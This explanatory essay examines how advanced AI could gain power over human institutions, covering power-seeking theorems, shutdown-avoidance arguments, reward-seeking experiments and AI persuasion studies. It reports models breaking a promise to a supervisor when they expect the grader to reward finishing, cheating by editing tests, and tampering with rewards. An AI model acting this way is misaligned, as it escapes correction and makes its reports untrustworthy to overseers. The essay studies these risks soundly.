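# How advanced AI systems could acquire and hold power relative to human institutions

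## What it means for an AI system to hold power

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, trade shares, help officials decide who gets a visa, and advise hundreds of millions of people. They mostly do this on someone's behalf. Researchers who study AI and power ask how a highly capable system, or many of them, could come to direct people, firms and states, and whether anyone could then take that power back. Leading AI researchers disagree about the danger. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that Yann LeCun, one of three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for computing, dismissed the existential threat as "preposterously ridiculous", while the other two, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, take it seriously. Much of the disagreement is about what future machines will be like, but some of it arises because people use "power", "control"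 and "takeover" to mean several different things.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on computers or in the world. An agent told to repair a program, for example, reads the code, runs tests, edits files and tries again until the tests pass. A system is misaligned if it reliably acts toward ends that its developers or users did not intend. Alignment is the opposite condition, and also the research that tries to bring it about. An institution is a lasting arrangement of roles and rules through which people decide and act together, such as a court, a company, an army or a central bank. Humans hold most of their power through institutions, since a general or a chief executive can do little without the people who carry out their orders.

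By late 2026, agents can complete large, well-specified projects. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines, largely without help, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). A team of 1,000 agents then did the same (Martin, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026), taking 30 hours (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the best models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). Agents do worse where success can't be checked automatically. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, although the newest models are close to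 meeting its standard (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Everyday work is also harder than benchmarks. Inside OpenAI, agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that projections from METR's tests overstate 33-fold the length of task that OpenAI's agents can complete at an 80% success rate. This weakness matters for power because running a ministry or a firm is mostly judgment.

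### Power to and power over

Bales starts from an old distinction in political theory between "power to", the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, and "power over", the ability to determine what others do or what options they have. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains power to by becoming wealthy, and patients gain it by recovering, without anyone having to lose. Power over always involves someone who is subject to it. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) illustrates the ways of exercising power over someone with Alice, who wants Bob to hand over his firm's secrets. She can break his arm, which damages his interests directly. She can threaten to break it, or hack his computer, which changes his options. Or she can show him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, which changes what he believes and wants.

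Bales shows that a simple argument for alarm is invalid because it conflates "power to" with "power over". The argument is that AI systems will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore lose power. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to gain power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will have the same subgoals, such as survival and resources. That thesis concerns "power to", but the premise that one party's gain is another's loss holds only for "power over". Supporting the conclusion therefore requires arguing either that AI systems would also gain power over people, or that the way they get and use "power to" would leave people worse off.

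Humans are disempowered when they lose the ability to steer the outcomes that matter to them, whether or not anyone seized it. Takeover is narrower and means that AI systems gain control of human affairs against the will of the humans who held it. Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment that a takeover might bring. Domination is being subject to illegitimate power. A basketball coach who runs training with the players' consent and for their good has power over them but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's say in the future of civilisation, and people could suffer it in comfort. Bales imagines humans who keep most of Earth's resources and flourish on them while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, leaving those humans with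 no say in nearly everything that happens.

How much power an AI system has reason to seek depends heavily on the scope of its goals. A system whose goal is to give advice on one share deal within the next minute would gain little from controlling a country. If the goal is to make as much money as possible, with no end date, then every resource helps and even minor human interference is worth removing. Ability matters too. An AI system has reason to rule people only if it is strong enough to do so but weak enough that their labour is useful to it or their resistance is a threat, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A system far above that range might leave people alone, but it might also take the land, energy and materials they live on, so the zone is a condition for domination but not for incapacitation.

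Bales ends with ten empirical claims on which the case for radical disempowerment leans:

- On goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven; some of their goals will be broad; humans will lack the control needed to keep those goals compatible with human flourishing; and the goals will reward power-seeking.
- On the means of success: some of these systems will be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks; they will outnumber humans; and humans will voluntarily hand them substantial power.
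- On circumstances: the Goldilocks zone exists; force works better than peaceful cooperation; and AI systems will seek power in settings where their gain disempowers others.

The case does not depend on all ten, and even all ten together would not guarantee the result. Bales considers the existing arguments for them speculative and the question unsettled. The voluntary handover requires the least speculation because governments already use automated systems in welfare, visa and sentencing decisions, as Lazar documents.

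### Capability, influence, authority and control

Capability is what a system can do given the chance. A model that could plan how to ruin a rival firm, but runs on a sealed test computer, has the capability but no power. To have the power to act, a system also needs access to resources such as accounts, machines, money, and people who will act on its messages.

Influence is any effect on what others believe or choose, and it gradually becomes power over them as it gets harder to escape. Lazar measures power by its degree, by how much of a person's life it affects, and by how many people one holder has it over, and he points out that small effects add up. In an evenly divided electorate, a system that changed each voter's chance of voting for a candidate by a fraction of a percent could decide the election while having almost no power over any single voter.

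Formal authority is a recognised right to decide. Authority and power can each exist without the other. A constitutional monarch signs laws but does not decide whether they pass, while an algorithm that sorts visa applications may determine the outcome of thousands of cases without holding any office.

Control is the hardest of these words to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that even writers who discuss its loss at length rarely define it. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose success is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise under this definition, because it will happen anyway. Control here means getting what one sets out to get, and command over others is at most a means to that. Humans can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it. For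 example, a court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence can no longer establish what happened, even though the system that produced the evidence doesn't control anything. People might also keep getting what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems around them.

Acquiring power is also different from holding it, because holding it depends on what others can do in response. An agent that obtains a company's passwords gains the power to access its systems, but it loses that power if the staff change the passwords that evening. A system can also hold power it never sought, because people gave it that power.

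### Three possible holders

When an AI system changes what people do, the power may belong to the system, to the people who direct it, or to no one.

Lazar argues that an agent very probably has power over someone if it can affect them substantially, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A program that merely applies fixed rules fails this test, and the power belongs to whoever put it in place. A system whose behaviour comes from its own learning, and which works at a speed and scale its operators cannot manage, may pass. Lazar thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users. This seems to overstate their power, since their developers can still retrain or withdraw them. But effective control comes in degrees, and withdrawing a product on which millions of people rely is hard in practice.

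In some cases, no one meets the criteria for holding power. Social theorists have long disputed whether social structures, meaning networks of roles, incentives and norms, have power over people or only determine which people have it. Lazar reserves the word "power" for agents. If he is right, an economy of firms and machines that runs without effective direction holds no power, strictly speaking, even though the people inside it may be unable to change its course. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become hybrids of humans and AI, and that others, where AI agents are faster or cheaper, will consist only of agents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a more extreme possibility, in which cultural systems operate mainly for and between AI systems. Humans in such a world would have lost their say without anyone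 having seized power from them.

### Four test cases

Suppose a minister has followed an AI adviser's every recommendation for three years but could ignore the next one. The adviser has no formal authority, but if different advice would have produced different policy, it has power over the minister for as long as the habit lasts. This power is about as weakly held as power can be, because one refusal ends it. However, the minister may lose the practical ability to refuse without anyone noticing. A minister who has let go the staff able to check the advice can still reject it, but without knowing whether it is wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found similar behavior in private life. Some users appeared to follow complete AI-written scripts word for word in value-laden personal decisions, and some treated the AI as an authority figure.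 The study measures disempowerment partly by how inaccurate people's beliefs about reality are. By that measure, following accurate advice does not disempower a minister, but following advice that misdescribes the world does, even if the minister chooses freely to follow it.

The reverse problem arises when a chief executive has a perfectly obedient system that does the work of the finance, legal and security departments. The board learns only what the executive lets it learn, and the employees who might once have refused an order are gone. By Lazar's test, the system has no power of its own despite its enormous capability, because it is under the executive's effective control. That would change only if the executive could no longer tell whether the system was following orders. Until then the executive holds the power, and many other people have lost their ability to steer the firm even though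 no AI takeover has occurred. Alignment would not fix this, because the system may be exactly aligned with the executive.

Bales, following the political philosopher Philip Pettit, treats "power over" as a capacity, which exists whether or not its holder uses it. Bales thinks that domination in this merely potential sense would follow fairly directly once capable and numerous AI systems ran crucial military and economic systems, unless the AI systems built institutions that restrained their own members. On this view, an AI system that runs a country's banks and armed drones and could seize the government on any day holds power even if it never does so. The citizens may also be disempowered, even though they vote, change laws and get what they voted for, which looks like control as Chin and colleagues define it. They get it only because the system allows it, and reliability that depends on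 someone else's restraint is not worth much. Bales grants that some may deny that unused power disempowers anyone. In practice, outside observers also cannot tell whether a system will never seize power or just has not done so yet.

The last case is a payment service that every country depends on too heavily to switch off. Such dependence creates leverage, which is anything one party can withhold from another or inflict on it, and so use in bargaining. But someone or something must be able to use it. The firm that operates the service can threaten to suspend it, and an AI agent with further goals perhaps could too, but software that only clears payments cannot. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic means of ever regaining it. Dependence alone does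 not meet that standard. If legislators can still rewrite the payment service's rules, or move its customers to a rival over ten years, they remain in charge despite depending on it. If no such options remain and no one directs the service, humans have lost power even though no one has gained it.

### Goals without consciousness or malice

None of these judgments depended on whether the AI system has experiences. Lazar notes that the conditions for exercising power are quite different from those for being sentient or for being a moral agent who can be blamed. Chin and colleagues reason similarly about goals. People say that a corporation "wants" to raise its share price without supposing that it feels anything, and an AI system can likewise count as setting goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), which compares futures in which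 AI is or isn't conscious, lists misalignment as a route to human disempowerment in both. Of the routes it lists, only retaliation requires a conscious AI.

An AI system does not need malice to hold power either. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review the argument from power-seeking, which concerns systems that seek power in pursuit of their goals, whatever those are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom they quote, describes an AI that "neither hates you, nor loves you" and has other uses for your atoms.

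A deeper objection, which Bales traces to the philosopher John Haugeland, is that nothing can have goals unless it "gives a damn", and that this requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales replies that future systems might come to give a damn, and that a less demanding kind of goal-directedness may be enough to justify the worry. This kind is visible in behaviour, such as changing methods when the first one fails and pursuing the same result when people put obstacles in the way. An agent that behaves like this will work against those obstacles whether or not it cares about anything.

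## Why an AI system might seek power

The argument from instrumental convergence is that an agent would seek power as a means to its goals, even if it did not care about power for its own sake. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with the example of a chess-playing robot. He reasoned that, unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could not win games while off, and would seek more resources to play better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), listing five subgoals that serve a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, reasoning better, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the example of an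 AI system that cleans a factory and is more likely to succeed if it can amass the supplies it needs.

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The system has goals that reach beyond its current task.
2. More resources, and freedom from shutdown, serve most such goals.
3. The system recognises this.
4. Nothing in its values or its situation outweighs the advantage.

Together they imply that the system will seek "power to". It will also seek power over people if taking what it needs is easier than trading for it and nothing prevents it from doing so.

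### Goals that outlast the task

LeCun objects that people will decide what machines want. In his view the urge to dominate evolved in social animals and does not come with intelligence, so a machine would have it only if someone put it there. In a public exchange in 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered him with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot has no urge to dominate anyone, but it cannot fetch coffee once it is off, so it has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off. LeCun thought engineers would add safeguards to the objective and fix any that fell short.

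Whether people set a machine's goals depends on how they build it. LeCun favours systems that plan toward objectives their engineers have written down. Developers of today's leading models mostly reward outputs they like, and training strengthens whatever inside the model produced those outputs, which may not be what anyone intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases. A game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. LeCun's objection therefore supports building a different kind of machine more than it supports trusting the present kind.

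Others accept that training may produce unintended goals but expect those goals to be short-term. In the comments on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one reader points out that training can favour sneaky power-seeking only if it helps the AI before the task ends, and tasks are currently short. The commenter agrees that a setup which seems bound to produce only short-term desires might produce long-term ones by accident, but thinks this supports a much weaker conclusion than doom. That seems right, although tasks are getting longer. An agent with a month-long project has time to benefit from extra money or computing power, even if it doesn't want them after the project ends.

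A system might also seek power in pursuit of a goal it can fully satisfy, such as making exactly a million paperclips, even though it has no obvious use for a second factory. Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that such a machine could never be quite certain it had made a million, so it might keep consuming resources to count them again. This argument applies to a machine that maximises its probability of success. A machine that stops once it is 99% sure has no reason to keep counting, but its goal doesn't rule out seizing power either. If taking over the factory is one of many plans that meet the 99% threshold, something other than the goal has to steer the machine toward a harmless plan.

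### Why more options serve most goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the claim that power serves most goals into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time. A very small case shows the idea:

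```
start ── left ───> shutdown
      └─ right ──> hall ──> outcome A
                        ├─> outcome B
                        └─> outcome C
```

Suppose the agent stays forever in whichever of the four end states it reaches, and is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the end states, one to each. In six of them, shutdown has the highest reward, so the agent goes left. In the other 18, A, B or C has the highest reward, so the agent goes right. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under three-quarters of the reward assignments, although none of them includes a separate reward for survival.

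The general proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown has the highest reward in an assignment, swapping its reward with A's makes A the best outcome. The same is true of B and C, so each assignment in which shutdown is best has three counterparts in which the hall is best. Turner and colleagues showed that this reasoning holds whenever one branch contains a copy of everything in the other, plus something more, provided that the agent gives the distant future nearly full weight. They also defined a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward in the tree is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 1/2 from shutdown and 3/4 from the hall.

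The objection about short-term goals has a counterpart in the mathematics, because the result depends heavily on how patient the agent is. If each reward comes only once, and A, B and C arrive one step later than shutdown, the hall is the better choice in a share of random reward assignments equal to 0.75 times the agent's discount factor. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values the next step relative to this one. When it is 0.9, the hall is better in about 68% of cases, and when it is below two-thirds, the hall is better in fewer than half.

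Summaries of the theorem sometimes overstate it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) describes the exceptions as edge cases, meaning reward functions that specifically reward termination. In the tree above, the exceptions are a quarter of all assignments. With 999 outcomes beyond the hall, they would be one in a thousand, so "almost all" can be true in an environment with many outcomes, but the theorem guarantees only "most".

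The theorem also has limited application to trained systems. It counts possible reward functions, but developers don't choose theirs at random. A company that rewards its model for accepting shutdown has deliberately chosen from the minority of reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is not optimal. Trained systems are also not optimal, although Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar results hold for many imperfect decision-makers, as long as someone could redirect them to a wide range of goals. I think the decisive problem with applying the theorem to trained systems is that the reward used in training may not be the goal the system learns.

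Training uses reward as a signal to adjust a network, and the network can learn behavior that scores well without pursuing reward or even representing it. Applying the theorem to such a system would first require knowing which goals training tends to produce.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the premise in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He finds that a rational agent with random desires would be biased only toward choices that leave less to chance, toward preserving its own desires, and toward choices that give it more choices later. He finds no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, because random desires are as likely to favour a world in which the agent is poor as one in which it is rich. Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

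The natural reply is that nobody will build a machine with random goals. Companies want systems that do useful work, and money, energy and computing power help with most useful work. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on which goals developers and training actually favour, instead of on a count of all possible goals. An optimist can make the same kind of claim by arguing that training favours goals people approve of.

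The philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes gaining some power from gaining a catastrophic amount of it. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems do not establish that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. In the tree example, the agent that walks into the hall gains options without doing anything to anyone. An agent that attacks its operators and loses ends up with fewer options than one that never tried. Defenders of the argument reply that people's ability to interfere is the main limit on a strong enough system's options, so removing that ability keeps the most options open. Whether that is true depends on how likely the system is to succeed, which no theorem about counting options can determine.

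### Motive, opportunity and incentive

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith first asks whether an AI system can make plans and carry them out coherently. He then asks whether it cares about the consequences of its actions, and over a long enough period for power to be useful. A system that meets both conditions may still have no incentive to go rogue, because the incentive depends on what it could gain, how likely it is to succeed, what would happen if it failed, and how well it could do without going rogue.

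An AI system may have a motive to seek power but no opportunity, for example if it runs on a sealed test computer. A system that runs a country's banks and drones has the opportunity, but outsiders cannot see whether it has the motive. A third system might have both and still do better by cooperating, because its operators already give it most of what its goals require. Goals that can be fully satisfied make power-seeking less attractive, even if they don't rule it out, because a system that has nearly met them has little to gain from a gamble. Values can also forbid certain means outright, just as an honest accountant who needs money does not weigh the benefits of embezzling it.

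Carlsmith worries that incentives may no longer help restrain a superintelligence. If a system has many routes to power, and nearly all of them would succeed with little downside, even a faint preference for more power could lead it to take one unless its inhibitions ruled out every route. With weaker systems, people can still make seeking power less likely to succeed or cooperating more rewarding. In Saklakov's formula for this choice, the result depends on the discount factor, the chance of shutdown and the losses from fighting.

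Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), a later essay in the same series, applies the distinction to remedies, separating techniques that control a system's motives from those that control its options. It calls situations in which a system could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". The plan begins by getting a system to follow instructions on safe inputs. The hard part is getting that good behaviour to carry over to dangerous inputs, where the first failure could leave no chance to correct it.

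### Whether training produces such motives

Most of the argument so far could have been made ten years ago, but researchers can now look for unintended motives in real models. The best-studied candidate is reward-seeking, which arises in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A reward-seeker bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards rather than on what its users or developers want.

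Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that does good work to please the grader usually produces the same output as one that does it because the user wants it. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour followed. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, and trained two copies of the same model on them. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The team measured reward-seeking by how much more often the first copy used the style its grader was said to reward than the second copy used that same style.

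The documents include a second party because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please the user. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences removes that explanation. The team used three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and three rivals to the grader: users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law that served as a control.

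*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies its method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots tended more to side with the grader, whichever rival the documents set against it. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the model's preference changed comparatively little between snapshots. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems and weaker on more realistic agent tasks.

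A test of honesty gave the most striking numbers. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish the job. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing and leaders who insist on honesty, and the other set reversed this:

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
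|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was honest when it predicted that honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model faced pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Some of the model's reasoning was explicit. In a separate test, the late model answered 4 when asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained a stray description of a grader that rewards even numbers.

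Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time, though on the other three sets of tasks the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly toward the grader. They also tested models that had learned to cheat on programming exercises by editing the tests. Cheating differs from reward-seeking, since a model can learn one narrow trick without thinking about graders at all, but one would expect the two to go together, and in these models they did. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the original, and 15 points in a cheating version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, up from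 2.

How far this generalises is uncertain. The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, without the safety training that a released product would have had. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), the first attempt at a replication outside the companies, applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The replication was a course project on a different model, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might mean only that the method needed adjusting. The result still counts against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning turns any model into a reward-seeker.

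The variety of training tasks may explain why some training runs produce reward-seeking and others don't. A trick that works on one kind of task doesn't help on the next, while working out what the grader rewards helps on nearly all of them. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to show that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it starts out very rare. Leading companies train their models on a wide variety of tasks, so if the toy model is right, the o3 result is more typical than the Olmo one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a more general framework. It breaks down the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning into measurable quantities, so that researchers can test such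 arguments against data.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training might favour because they lead a model to do well under selection, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it does not teach the model to defy them. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy.

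### From seeking reward to seeking power

A model that writes code to please a grader is still far from one that seeks power. It may not meet the first of the four premises above. If its only goal is a high score on the present task, that goal ends when the score arrives. Such a model would have little reason to acquire a data centre to improve its score on a programming exercise due in ten minutes.

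However, the experiments cannot show whether the model cares only about the score. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which values the grader's approval for its own sake, from an instrumental one, which seeks approval to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. An instrumental reward-seeker is already seeking power in a small way. The two behave alike while a grader is present, and the method measures the same gap for both. The o3 results do not require the more worrying explanation, so it would be a mistake to cite them as evidence that models are scheming for control.

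A terminal reward-seeker could become dangerous in a different way. If its tasks ran for months, or if it cared about future rewards as well as the present one, it could gain more by controlling how rewards are assigned than by doing the work. It would then have a reason to stop people from correcting the score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes several ways such motives might lead to human disempowerment, and calls its analysis inherently speculative. The first step, interfering with the scoring, is less speculative. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four training games with built-in loopholes, one of which allowed them to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit such loopholes without being told to.

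A reward-seeker is in one respect easier to govern than a system with its own ambitions, because whoever controls the reward has leverage over it. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But a reward-seeker's good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, since it may behave well only because it thinks someone is scoring it. The leverage also depends on people being able to judge the work. As systems take on tasks their operators cannot check, a reward-seeker has reason to produce whatever looks right to them.

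## How AI systems gain influence over people

Even a system with a motive to seek power depends on people, who own the machines it runs on, sign contracts and can switch it off. It can get their cooperation in four ways. Persuasion changes what people believe or want. Reliance is the habit of acting on a system's output without checking it, and it can form without the system arguing for anything. Payment gives people a reason to do a job whatever they think of the employer. Coercion threatens people with something worse if they refuse. A person who directs an AI system can use it to influence others in all four ways, and in most of the experiments on persuasion the system was following a researcher's instructions.

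### Persuasion

To persuade someone, an AI system needs a way to reach them and enough of their attention to make a case. The usual obstacles are that people are busy, already hold views, and hear from others who disagree.

The largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model for about nine minutes. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, they moved an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start.

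The same experiments tested what makes a model persuasive. Telling it about the person it was talking to added less than one point, and ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6. Telling it to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Extra training for persuasion made a small open model as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this ability won't stay with the largest companies. However, when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, since a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive.

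Models are also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in typed conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched participants with either an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them beforehand.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
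|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The models' advantage came from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. Someone speaking face to face or writing to a friend might therefore do better against an AI than these debaters, who were writing to strangers.

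People can change their answers in a survey without acting on them, so later experiments measured actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The AI instructions that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. In the contest with human experts, participants could also give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and one with a professional fundraiser by 7 pence. Both signing and donating required very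 little of participants.

The effects of AI persuasion fade over time. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the change remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that somewhat more than half remained after five weeks. In a follow-up with participants from the contest with human experts, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. An AI system that needed people to keep a belief for years would probably have to keep talking to them.

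An argument loses little of its persuasiveness when people know it comes from a machine. Chen and colleagues had a chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and it was equally persuasive to both groups. In an experiment described in *Nature*'s commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They knew that it would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their preferences (Nature Asia, 2025).

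In one experiment, hidden persuasion by a chatbot had far less effect than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions differ, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In votes on a concrete proposal, hidden persuasion would produce a shift of about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish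 from zero, and the open conversation a shift of about 21 points.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in the first group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. But users whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded, so a passing remark is probably much weaker than a full argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would be easier to catch, and outsiders could check for this by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company might achieve more.

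### What a shift of a few points means

The AI shifted people's views by an average of 13 points, but it could not decide what any particular person would think. Among people who initially opposed its position, 48% supported it after the conversation, so even the most effective persuader in the study failed with about half of its opponents. Most of the effect wore off within months. The AI had influence over these people, but not the reliable success that Chin and colleagues call control.

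Small shifts can still decide a close vote, as in Lazar's evenly divided electorate. If a chatbot used by five million people moves one in a hundred of them from one side of a referendum to the other, 50,000 votes switch and the margin changes by 100,000. This decides the result only if the margin would otherwise be smaller than that, the chatbot pushes everyone in the same direction shortly before the vote, and no rival pushes equally hard the other way. The chatbot also has to get people to listen. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading a voter by chatbot cost $48 to $74, against $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning could reach large numbers of people far more easily.

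An AI system looking for an accomplice needs only one person to agree. If one person in a thousand would do what it asks, and it asks a thousand people, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The average effects measured in surveys are a poor guide to this risk, which depends on the most willing person rather than the typical one. The main protection is that any of the roughly 999 people who refuse can report the request.

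### Reliance

People who rely on an AI system accept its output without considering an argument for it, which persuasion would at least require. This kind of influence requires a system with a record of being useful and users who cannot easily check its work or no longer bother to. The system doesn't need a motive, since the habit of relying on it can grow out of ordinary good service.

Evidence suggests that many people act on what AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants judged a decision made by experts, discussed it with an AI and judged it again. Between 38% and 44% of them, depending on how the AI behaved, went from approving the decision to rejecting it. Participants who knew more about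 AI were more likely to make this switch. However, one conversation cannot show whether these people deferred to the AI or found its reasons convincing, and only deference counts as reliance.

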